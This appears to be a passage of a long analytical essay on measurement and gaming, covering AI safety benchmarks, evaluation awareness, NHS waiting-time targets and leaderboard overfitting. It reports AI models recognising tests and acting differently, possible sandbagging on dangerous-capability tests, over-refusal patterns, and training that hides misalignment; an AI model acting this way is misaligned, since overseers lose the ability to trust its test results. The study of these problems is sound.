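2. For each benchmark, they estimated every model's ability, θ, together with every question's difficulty, *b*, and discrimination, *a*. Their formula for the chance of a safe answer was P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). The chance is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, and a higher *a* makes it change more sharply around that point.
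3. They took the 134 models with complete scores and looked for a small number of underlying factors that could account for the differences in their eight abilities.

One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and three explained 77 per cent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore concluded that no single safety ability could summarise the results. The table shows their three factors and how each benchmark marks its answers.

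| Factor | Benchmarks | Marking method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Specialised scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and models score higher by answering them. Its scores correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where models score higher by refusing harmful requests. Models that refused harmful requests more often therefore tended to refuse harmless ones more often too, so part of a good refusal score may just reflect general caution.

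The names of the factors deserve less trust. The benchmarks in each group share a marking method, which may partly explain why their scores agree. Do-Not-Answer also fits poorly in the truthfulness group, because it tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the names summaries rather than validated constructs, and say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. The case against a single factor is stronger. Language models marked both the refusal tests and OR-Bench-Hard, so the marking method doesn't explain why their scores move in opposite directions.

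The opposition makes a simple average misleading. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and only one rewards answering harmless ones. Suppose a careful model refuses 80 per cent of the harmful requests and answers 90 per cent of the harmless ones. Its average over those six benchmarks is (5 × 80 + 90)/6, or about 82 per cent. A model that refuses everything is useless, but its average is slightly higher, at (5 × 100 + 0)/6, or about 83 per cent.

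Even one benchmark can mix several qualities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a public ranking of models run from Stanford University. Four of its datasets appear to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent, so they barely separated the 81 models.

That left HarmBench, which contains direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate ability for each type of request predicted held-out answers better than the best statistical model with a single ability. The copyright questions stood out most, and Stewart and colleagues think this is probably because reproducing a text depends mainly on whether a model memorised it, which has little to do with whether it recognises harm. The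 statistical model with separate abilities still predicted somewhat better after they removed those questions.

Mixing the types can also create apparent differences between companies. On 13 of the 398 questions, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had different chances of passing even when their overall ability was the same. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three types separately, only one such question remained. They warn that the separate scores could have absorbed genuine differences. The result also depends on two AI judges and a rule that counted an answer as safe only if both gave it full marks.

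### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise simply because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score derived from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and with the computation used in training. The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

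Suppose a truthfulness test asks about common misconceptions. A model that has learned more facts will score higher, even if its developer did nothing to make it honest. The higher score is accurate, but the developer can't credit it to safety work, and a more knowledgeable model may also be better at deceiving people when it has a reason to.

This criticism applies to how people allocate credit and research money, and applies less to decisions about whether to release a model. Users benefit from fewer false answers whatever caused the improvement. Release decisions are still difficult because the same increase in ability can create dangers the test doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-2, an early language model, with GPT-5. GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable, but someone could misuse it to design weapons, which GPT-2 was too weak to help with.

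Later work has found another way for a safety score to rise without much gain in safety. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic describes training that reduced the measured rate of harmful actions by models working on their own, but did not reduce misalignment on separate audits that the researchers had held out. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Other methods worked better, including training on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, which improved behaviour even in situations very unlike the training material. The original score improved in both cases, but the held-out audits allowed the researchers to tell them apart.

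### From written biology tests to a laboratory

The second assumption is that a test result carries over to real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, said it was "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Research on biological weapons allows a rare comparison between a written test and something closer to real use.

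*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* describes four written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI gave its o3 model. On one, o3 scored too near the top for the test to measure much further progress. On the other three, it matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI said that several of its biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

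Hong and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks, either with help from AI models available in mid-2025 or with the internet only. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet only.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.2 to 2.8. The results are therefore consistent with AI help cutting a novice's chance of success by about four-fifths or almost tripling it. The trial shows no sign of a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

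The individual tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them. Novices with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In a post-hoc analysis, which researchers design after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help increased success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95 per cent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so it included both a drop of about a quarter and more than a doubling. Post-hoc estimates deserve less weight than planned ones because researchers can choose among many analyses.

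The written tests and the trial are compatible because the tests measured the knowledge a model could supply, while the trial measured what a beginner could do with it. A beginner has to ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out the steps by hand. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar point, that existing evaluations arguably leave out important physical obstacles. The trial also has limits, since its tasks stood in for a dangerous project, its participants may have been less persistent than a determined attacker, and its models are now well over a year old.

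Results suggest that newer models help more with the written part of the work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from an exercise in which people worked on two research scenarios with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model saved a lot of time on plans that the graders didn't expect to work, and nobody has yet shown how much of that saving would carry over to laboratory work.

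Tests also miss harms nobody thought to look for. Yu and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed covered only risks researchers already knew about, usually with prompts fixed in advance. About a third stated which risks they left out.

### Evaluation awareness

The families in Campbell's income experiment knew that their payments would stop after three years, which may have changed how they behaved. A model can also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then acts differently, its test behaviour is a poor sample of its ordinary behaviour.

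Evaluation awareness can grow during training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported in 2025 that the measured rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. However, this result comes from a single experimental training run, and a model can recognise a test without changing what it does.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer to changes in behaviour. Anthropic has an AI judge review evidence of what is going on inside a model during an audit, and score whether the model treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a real choice. The judge found this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The figure can't be compared with the 20.6 per cent because the methods differ.

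cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of its effect. Simple arithmetic shows why the effect matters. Let *w* be the share of tests in which a model recognises the test, *r* its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't, and *s* its rate when it does. The rate that testers observe is:

observed rate = (1 − w) × r + w × s

In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so *s* is zero and the true rate, *r*, is the observed rate divided by (1 − *w*). The true rate would then be 1.75 times the observed rate if *w* were 43 per cent, an error a cautious developer could allow for, but 20 times the observed rate if *w* were 95 per cent.

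This correction works only if the recognised tests are otherwise similar to the rest, and they may not be. UK AISI built a tool to make its tests of AI research assistants more realistic. When it ran real tasks through the tool, models couldn't reliably distinguish the resulting versions from the originals, but the scenarios designed to reveal unsafe behaviour remained somewhat recognisable. If models mainly recognise the scenarios that matter most, the other transcripts contain little evidence about dangerous behaviour. AISI found no sabotage by any of the models it tested, but by the rule of three, this result only limits how high the rate of sabotage could be under the conditions of the test. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist judged that a mock test made for fun was, in some respects, written with more attention to realism than most of the serious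 tests whose prompts the writer had inspected.

Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of some real cybersecurity incidents, two models took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, but still at worrying rates. Each time, they acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better in a real one, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to real environments. A developer who knows only that awareness is common therefore can't tell whether to adjust a score up or down.

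Models may also underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make a low score falsely reassuring. To see whether this could be detected, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave differently when tested. Two statistical checks together caught 94 to 97 per cent of these runs. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

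### How a score becomes a release decision

According to NPR, developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test it again before deciding whether to release it. No major developer releases a model just because its score passes a fixed mark. A strong result in hacking or biology might lead a developer to block certain requests, and bad behaviour might lead it to disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review, while Google DeepMind combines automated tests with teams of people who try to break the model's safeguards.

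Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of misalignment with eight main claims, one of which is that a model is very unlikely to have a severe hidden flaw that affects its behaviour everywhere. Four lines of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says the company keeps parallel lines of argument because more realistic tests may not be enough.

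The value of several lines of evidence depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of four lines cuts the odds of a hidden flaw to a third. If they are independent, together they cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value. If one mistake could make all four look reassuring, such as failing to notice that models behave differently in tests, together they may cut the odds to only slightly less than a third. Experience with earlier models gives some protection against such a mistake, because part of that experience comes from real use.

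The model a developer tests may also differ from the product it releases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model. Testing without the safeguards gives an idea of the danger if someone gets around them, although the public can't use that version. The score with safeguards shows what an ordinary user would encounter, but it can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Both scores are useful in deciding whether to release a model. The harness also affects safety scores, as it does ordinary benchmark scores.

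Critics object most to how developers get from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argued that developers usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. Redwood Research examined claims that depend on an alignment assessment being good enough to find any serious problem. Anthropic had used such a claim to conclude that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, though the company was only "moderately confident". Redwood argued that neither current capability tests nor auditing games, in which investigators search for a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model, strongly support such confidence.

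Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He agreed with its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it. He rejected its decision on the automation of AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. He still concedes that the process usually leads to good decisions.

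### The case for combining scores with judgement

Someone has to decide whether to release a model, and waiting for a perfect test is also a decision. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says there is no perfect answer to how safe a model is but calls evaluations the best tool available. Experts can also correct for known faults. A reviewer who knows that a model refuses harmless medical questions can give less weight to its high refusal rate, which a fixed pass mark would not allow.

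A test doesn't have to predict harm accurately to justify a precaution. Suppose the evidence leaves a 5 per cent chance that a model would seriously help an attacker, the resulting harm would cost 100 times as much as a set of safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent most of it. The safeguards are worth having even though the model is probably harmless. Anthropic made this kind of decision when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 precautions. Epoch AI found no strong evidence in the existing biology tests that AI could enable amateurs to develop weapons, but it judged the decision largely justified because it thought the tests made the danger plausible. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because its results weren't available at the time and don't rule out a moderate effect.

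The same reasoning gives much less support to a decision that a model is safe, because even a 5 per cent chance of serious harm is a good reason to add safeguards. The company making the judgement also wants to sell the model, which is one reason Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access.

A low score can be strong evidence of safety when the test is much easier than the real task. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it, provided the test measured the model's full ability. Developers could rely on that argument while their models did badly on written biology tests, but they no longer could once o3 had matched or beaten the experts on most of those tests.

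## Would judgement without numbers do better?

Experienced people were in charge at both JPMorgan and Texas City, and a risk manager judged JPMorgan's correct warning to be "garbage". The two failures are therefore weak evidence that organisations should rely less on figures and more on experienced people. A flawed number may still be better than whatever people would use in its place, and its errors are easier to find. A supervisor can count the days on which a bank's losses exceeded its VaR, but can count a director's wrong hunches only if she wrote them down.

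### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. In the clinical method, an expert considers the case informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or fixed rule produces the prediction. Both can use the same interview ratings, test results and life history, so the comparison is about how to combine the evidence, and experts may still be needed to collect it.

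Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that mechanical prediction, which uses a formula, was "almost invariably equal to or superior" to expert judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found it about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In about half, the two performed about equally, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper.

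One likely reason is that a formula always treats the same evidence in the same way. Suppose an equation's forecasts correlate 0.6 with outcomes. An expert gives the same evidence the same weights on average, but tiredness and the memory of his last case shift his verdicts at random. If those shifts make the variance of his verdicts 50% higher than that of the equation's forecasts, his correlation falls to 0.6/√1.5, or 0.49.

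Only eight of the 136 studies clearly favoured the experts. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that the experts had. Meehl gave the example of a formula which predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

Experts can see too many exceptions to a rule. If a rule for yes-or-no predictions is right 75 per cent of the time, overriding it helps only in a group of cases where it would be wrong more than half the time. The expert therefore has to find cases where the rule errs more than twice as often as usual. Extra information doesn't guarantee that they will, and Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to rules when the evidence included a clinical interview.

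This is strong evidence about predicting health and behaviour, but much weaker evidence about preventing disasters. Researchers could build and test those formulas because they had many cases with known outcomes, which no one has for refinery explosions. The people who supplied the data also usually had less to gain from manipulating the formula's result than a trader has from getting around a risk limit.

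### A larger risk in a greener box

Organisations that lack the data for a formula often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Staff place each danger in a cell, and the cell's colour determines how urgently they deal with it. Even when the bands have names such as "improbable" and "major" instead of numbers, as they often do, the matrix can give false confidence, because a manager who sees a green cell may conclude that the danger can wait.

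The risk analyst Tony Cox proved in 2008 that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Take a company whose possible losses run up to £1m:

| Chance in a year | Loss up to £500,000 | Loss above £500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Yellow | Red |
| Up to 50% | Green | Yellow |

A flood has a 40 per cent chance of costing £350,000, so its expected loss is £140,000. A fire has a 10 per cent chance of costing £650,000, so its expected loss is £65,000. The flood is rated green and the fire yellow, so the company deals with the fire first, although the flood's expected loss is more than twice as large.

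A finer grid doesn't remove the problem. Suppose adjacent green and yellow cells both cover probabilities from 1 to 10 per cent, but the yellow cell covers larger losses. A 10 per cent chance of a loss just below the border between them is rated green, and a 1 per cent chance of a loss just above it is rated yellow, even though the green risk has almost ten times the expected loss.

How much this matters depends on the risks a company faces. If all probabilities and losses in the table's range are equally likely and the two are unrelated, the matrix ranks about 58 per cent of random pairs correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, and gives the rest the same colour. That is much better than guessing. But Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random ranking can beat the matrix when larger losses are less likely.

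To see how this happens on the same grid, suppose that for every risk on the company's list, the probability and the loss in millions of pounds add up to 0.75, as they do for the flood and the fire. Risks with probabilities between 25 and 50 per cent are then green, and each has an expected loss of at least £125,000. The rest are yellow, and each has an expected loss below that. So whenever two risks have different colours, the matrix gives the higher rating to the one with the smaller expected loss.

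Real lists won't follow that line exactly, but small leaks are more common than explosions, and many other dangers follow a similar pattern. Wolters Kluwer, a business-information company, quotes Cox's warning that such a negative correlation "may be common in practice". Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's argument on the risk of infection from tainted blood. They confirmed that the problem could occur with real data but found that its practical scope was limited. They thought a matrix could still inform decisions if users understood the flaw.

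If a loss of £650,000 would bankrupt the company, its managers may reasonably look beyond expected loss and worry more about the fire. But the matrix doesn't record that reason. Moving the border from £500,000 to £700,000 would turn the fire green without changing the company's finances. Staff who can place a risk in a band can usually also write down a rough probability and loss, which others can then question.

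### England's waiting-time targets

Formulas and written estimates are easier to defend when nobody's job depends on them. Under Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. From 2000, England's National Health Service (NHS) provided an unusually good test of that claim.

NHS care is free, and patients wait for non-emergency surgery. In 2000 the government announced targets for the maximum wait for admission, which would fall in stages from 18 months to six months by the end of 2005. The targets used waiting time as a proxy for timely, good care. The government also published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, a policy critics called "targets and terror".

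Scotland had a similar health service to England's but didn't adopt the policy. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared the share of patients with long waits before and after 2000 in each country, then subtracted Scotland's change from England's. This gives the policy's effect if the two countries would have followed the same trend without it, and they found no significant difference in trend before the policy.

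The waiting lists were also unreliable. Scotland's published figures left out patients whom hospitals had coded as unavailable, for example after they turned down a date. The researchers therefore made three estimates, two from the waiting lists and one from records that hospitals complete when patients go home. Neither government used these discharge records to judge hospitals on waiting times. The table shows how much more the share of long waits fell in England than in Scotland, in percentage points.

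| Wait longer than | Lists, without Scotland's coded patients | Lists, with Scotland's coded patients | Discharge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.1 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| 9 months | 4.1 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 12 months | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

The lowest estimates amount to falls of about 20, 35 and 60 per cent from the 1997 levels. The last column is the best evidence that the improvement was real, because hospitals had little reason to falsify discharge records and those records include time patients spent off the official list.

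The discharge records also show that England's official figures understated long waits. The official share of patients waiting over 12 months dropped from a high of 5.6 per cent to zero, while the share in the discharge records ranged from 7.4 down to 2.4 per cent. Some of the gap may come from legitimate differences in how the two sources treat postponed operations. Even so, the official figures were roughly right that the share had fallen by about five percentage points, but wrong that nobody still waited more than a year.

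Money explains some of the gain. When Propper and colleagues controlled for the number of NHS staff per person, their lowest six-month estimate fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points but remained statistically significant. They also couldn't separate the effect of the limits from the effects of the sanctions and the attention to individual hospitals, so the study doesn't show that a published limit would work without the threat to managers' jobs.

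Scotland's record suggests that pressure alone doesn't explain bad statistics. Its managers faced no comparable threat, yet the published share of patients waiting over a year stayed at or near zero throughout. With the coded patients included, the average was 11.7 per cent. That figure may be too high, because staff kept poor records of patients left out of the count, but the published figure was clearly too reassuring.

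### What hospitals did to reach the limits

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What’s Measured Is What Matters*, gathered evidence that some of the gains reported across the English NHS were false or came at patients' expense:

- In a third of ambulance trusts, staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes, the limit for life-threatening emergencies.
- Some emergency departments kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit.
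- Nine hospital trusts had made improper changes to their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the changes were mistakes by junior staff, and others appeared deliberate.
- One hospital met its limit for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no limit. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Patient surveys suggest how much the official figures exaggerated the improvement in emergency waiting times. According to official data, the share of patients who spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004–05. The share of surveyed patients who reported spending less than four hours there rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if their errors were about the same each year, less than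 half of the official gain was real.

Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the data. They suspected that central government preferred not to look, and concluded that the extent of genuine improvement was unknown. That conclusion was reasonable for the NHS as a whole in 2006, but the discharge records later provided better evidence for hospital admissions.

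*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found both improvement and gaming in the same hospitals' records. The average wait fell by 13 days, and hospitals treated more non-emergency patients without apparent cuts in emergency care. Hospitals also suspended some patients from the waiting lists, or removed them, to improve their figures. The researchers found no sign that quality had suffered, but the Office of Health Economics (2016) notes that they measured quality by death and readmission rates. Those rates would not capture harm such as an outpatient going blind after a cancelled appointment.

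### How much gaming would cancel the gain?

Hospitals could have faked the improvement by hiding patients. To account for a 20 per cent fall in waits over six months, they would have had to hide one in five long-waiting patients across England. Spot checks in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts, or 7 per cent. If those 41 trusts were typical, and each cheating trust hid all its long waits, the national figure would have fallen by about 7 per cent, a third of the estimated effect. With only 41 trusts checked, the true share of cheating trusts could have been as high as 20 per cent, just enough to fake the whole fall if they hid all their long waits. Subtler methods, such as suspending patients, were probably more common than outright misreporting, but the discharge records count the time patients spent suspended.

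Moving the wait to before the official clock started would have been easier. The clock started when a specialist decided to admit a patient, so a 13-day delay before that decision would have cancelled the average gain without appearing in the discharge records. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) describes research by Marques and colleagues on hospital records from 2006 to 2009, when something like this happened. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time in hospital care before treatment did not, because patients with short official waits had spent longer in preparation before joining the list. The comparison with Scotland can't rule out some shifting of this kind in the earlier period, though the later research doesn't show that the earlier gain was also an illusion.

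Harm to other patients could offset the benefit of a real reduction in waiting times. Propper and colleagues valued the reduction in waiting beyond six months at about £58m a year. They considered this a minimum because it left out any benefit to people with shorter waits. If preventing one person's blindness is worth £1m, a figure chosen for simplicity, 58 extra cases of blindness a year would offset this gain. The eye clinic had 25 cases in two years, or 12.5 a year, so five hospitals with the same record would exceed that number.

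That calculation compares a benefit from shorter waits for admission with a harm caused by a separate limit on eye appointments, so it doesn't establish whether the policy as a whole did more good than harm. It shows why the percentage of managers who cheat is a poor measure of the damage. A few hospitals that cancel the wrong appointments could do enough harm to outweigh the national benefit, even if dozens of others do little harm by relabelling patients who were about to have surgery anyway.

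### When numbers help and when judgement does

A measure is most useful when the outcome occurs often and soon enough to expose its errors, and when the people who can change the figure gain little by distorting it. Psychological predictions often meet these conditions. In England's hospitals, outcomes were frequent and prompt enough, but the hospitals had strong reasons to distort the figures. The policy still seems to have shortened waits, perhaps because the proxy was close to what patients wanted. A hospital could reduce its long waits by operating on the people who had waited longest. A refinery, by contrast, could lower its injury rate by handing out gloves without reducing the risk of an explosion.

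The case of Harold Shipman shows how much the incentive to game a measure matters. Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Bevan and Hood report that a statistical check on deaths in each practice, applied to past records, would have identified him in 1988. They thought the check would probably have failed if he had known about it, because he seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. But he would have had to kill fewer people to stay below a known threshold, so even a measure that people can game may limit the harm they do.

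Judgement has the advantage when outcomes are rare, conditions have changed, or the number is easy to manipulate. This advantage comes from observation and reasoning rather than experience of the outcome, because experts also learn little from disasters they have never seen. For example, a supervisor restarting a refinery unit can notice a faulty level gauge and work out what will happen if the tower overfills. A formula fitted to past startups would include the gauge only if someone had already thought to record it.

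How the number is used also matters. A rough figure may be enough to start a discussion about a trading desk's VaR or, as Hardt argues, to rank AI models, but claiming that a danger is below a fixed limit requires a much more accurate one.

Some dangers are easier to find by talking to staff. In the 1990s, a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol had a very high death rate. The unit did not try to hide its figures, and its staff were distressed by what was happening. Bevan and Hood point out that those deaths would not have damaged the hospital's star rating if the system had existed then, because the rating gave such deaths little or no weight. An inspector who visited the unit might have heard about them from the nurses.

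## How can a test be made harder to optimise for?

One way to make a test harder to optimise for is to hide it from the people it judges. The statistical check that would have identified Harold Shipman depended on his not knowing about it, and AI developers and competition organisers hide held-out tests for the same reason. Other methods limit how far people optimise for an imperfect proxy, so that they stop before it fails. Some of these methods prevent gaming, while others only detect it. Hiding a test also makes it harder for outsiders to find its faults.

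### How a hidden test wears out

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives contestants the test questions but withholds the answers. Contestants submit predictions and see a score. Each score reveals a little about the answers, so a contestant who collects enough scores can do well without learning anything about the subject.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a simple way to do this. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions.

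1. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Most score within a percentage point of 50 per cent.
2. She keeps the sets that scored above 50 per cent, about 500 of them. Their average score is 50.6 per cent.
3. For each question, she submits the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the majority of 500 such votes is right much more often than any one of them. By a normal approximation, the combined answers score as follows:

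| Random sets submitted | Score on the 4,000 questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 50% |

The gain is roughly 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions. Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the gain, and quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

Kaggle's main defence is to split the test questions. Some determine the public score shown during the competition, and the rest determine a private score that decides the winner. When Blum and Hardt simulated their attack with 4,000 public and 8,000 private questions, the public score rose while the private one stayed near 50 per cent. Comparing the two scores reveals the attack, but the public score will still mislead anyone who reads it before the competition ends.

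Real contestants seem to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Where the score was the percentage of correct answers, any inflation was typically below one percentage point, even among the best submissions. Most of the exceptions had an obvious flaw, such as a public test with only 90 questions or a test drawn entirely from seven people's brain recordings. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more worrying, but it highlights the competitions with the largest gaps between the two scores.

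Blum and Hardt suggest this is partly because contestants learn little from the score when they use it only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best. Kaggle also limits how often they can submit. Since the private score decides who wins, inflating the public score doesn't help them win. That last reason doesn't hold for an AI company that advertises its public score, so Kaggle's record is weaker evidence about AI benchmarks than it looks.

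ARC Prize had more cause for concern with ARC-AGI-1, its original set of visual puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles. Random guessing wouldn't work, because each answer is a whole grid of coloured cells, but contestants could still learn which changes to their programs raised the score. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers used one hidden set of 120 puzzles for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final result. *ARC Prize 2024* says that such a split "eliminates the risk" of overfitting to the final set. That is true within one competition, but if the organisers reuse the final set every year, contestants will overfit to it too, only more slowly.

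A small hidden set is also poor at detecting overfitting. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a system that scored 76.1 per cent on the public puzzles used to tune it and 72.9 per cent on hidden ones, and takes the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. With 120 puzzles in each set, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, so the result is compatible with anything from no overfitting to a good deal of it.

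### Giving away less with each answer

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Of 1,000 random submissions, only seven or eight on average will beat every earlier one, so the attacker learns very little. The largest possible error grows roughly with the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*, far more slowly than √(*k*/*n*).

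They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking barely changed. The original competition had shown little overfitting, so this is evidence that the Ladder doesn't harm honest contestants. The evidence that it stops cheats comes from simulations.

Other researchers soon found ways around the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant with unlimited accounts can open a new one for every submission, so that no submission has a previous best to beat. It also calculates that guaranteeing an error below one percentage point would take about a million test questions, though it accepts that the Ladder may do better in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that needs no extra accounts. The attacker adds one feature to her model at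 a time and keeps whichever feature caused the last jump in her score. With a small test and unlimited submissions, she can build a model entirely from features that raise her score only by chance.

The reusable holdout lets an analyst check many patterns against the same hidden data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed it (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015) for analysts who have their own training data and want to know whether a pattern they found there is real.

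1. She submits a rule, for example one that predicts 63 per cent of her training cases correctly.
2. A program works out how often the rule is right on the hidden data.
3. If the two figures are close, it returns her own figure, so she learns only that the rule holds up.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

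The program also adds noise to the cut-off for "close", so she can't work out the hidden figure by approaching the cut-off from both sides.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no rule's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. Their analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a rule. When she reused an ordinary hidden set, the rule's measured accuracy was over 63 per cent. With the reusable holdout, the measured accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true figure. When they planted 20 attributes that did predict the label, she still found a good rule.

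Unlike a split test, this method prevents overfitting, but the guarantee requires a very large number of hidden cases. For 1,000 answers correct to within 4 points, with 95 per cent confidence and a limit of ten failures, the theorem would require more than 100 million. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

The program can confirm an enormous number of sound rules, but the number of bad ones it can handle is limited. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this limit grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set. On a shared leaderboard, one careless or malicious contestant could submit enough bad rules to reach the limit for everyone.

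### Hidden answers and decoys

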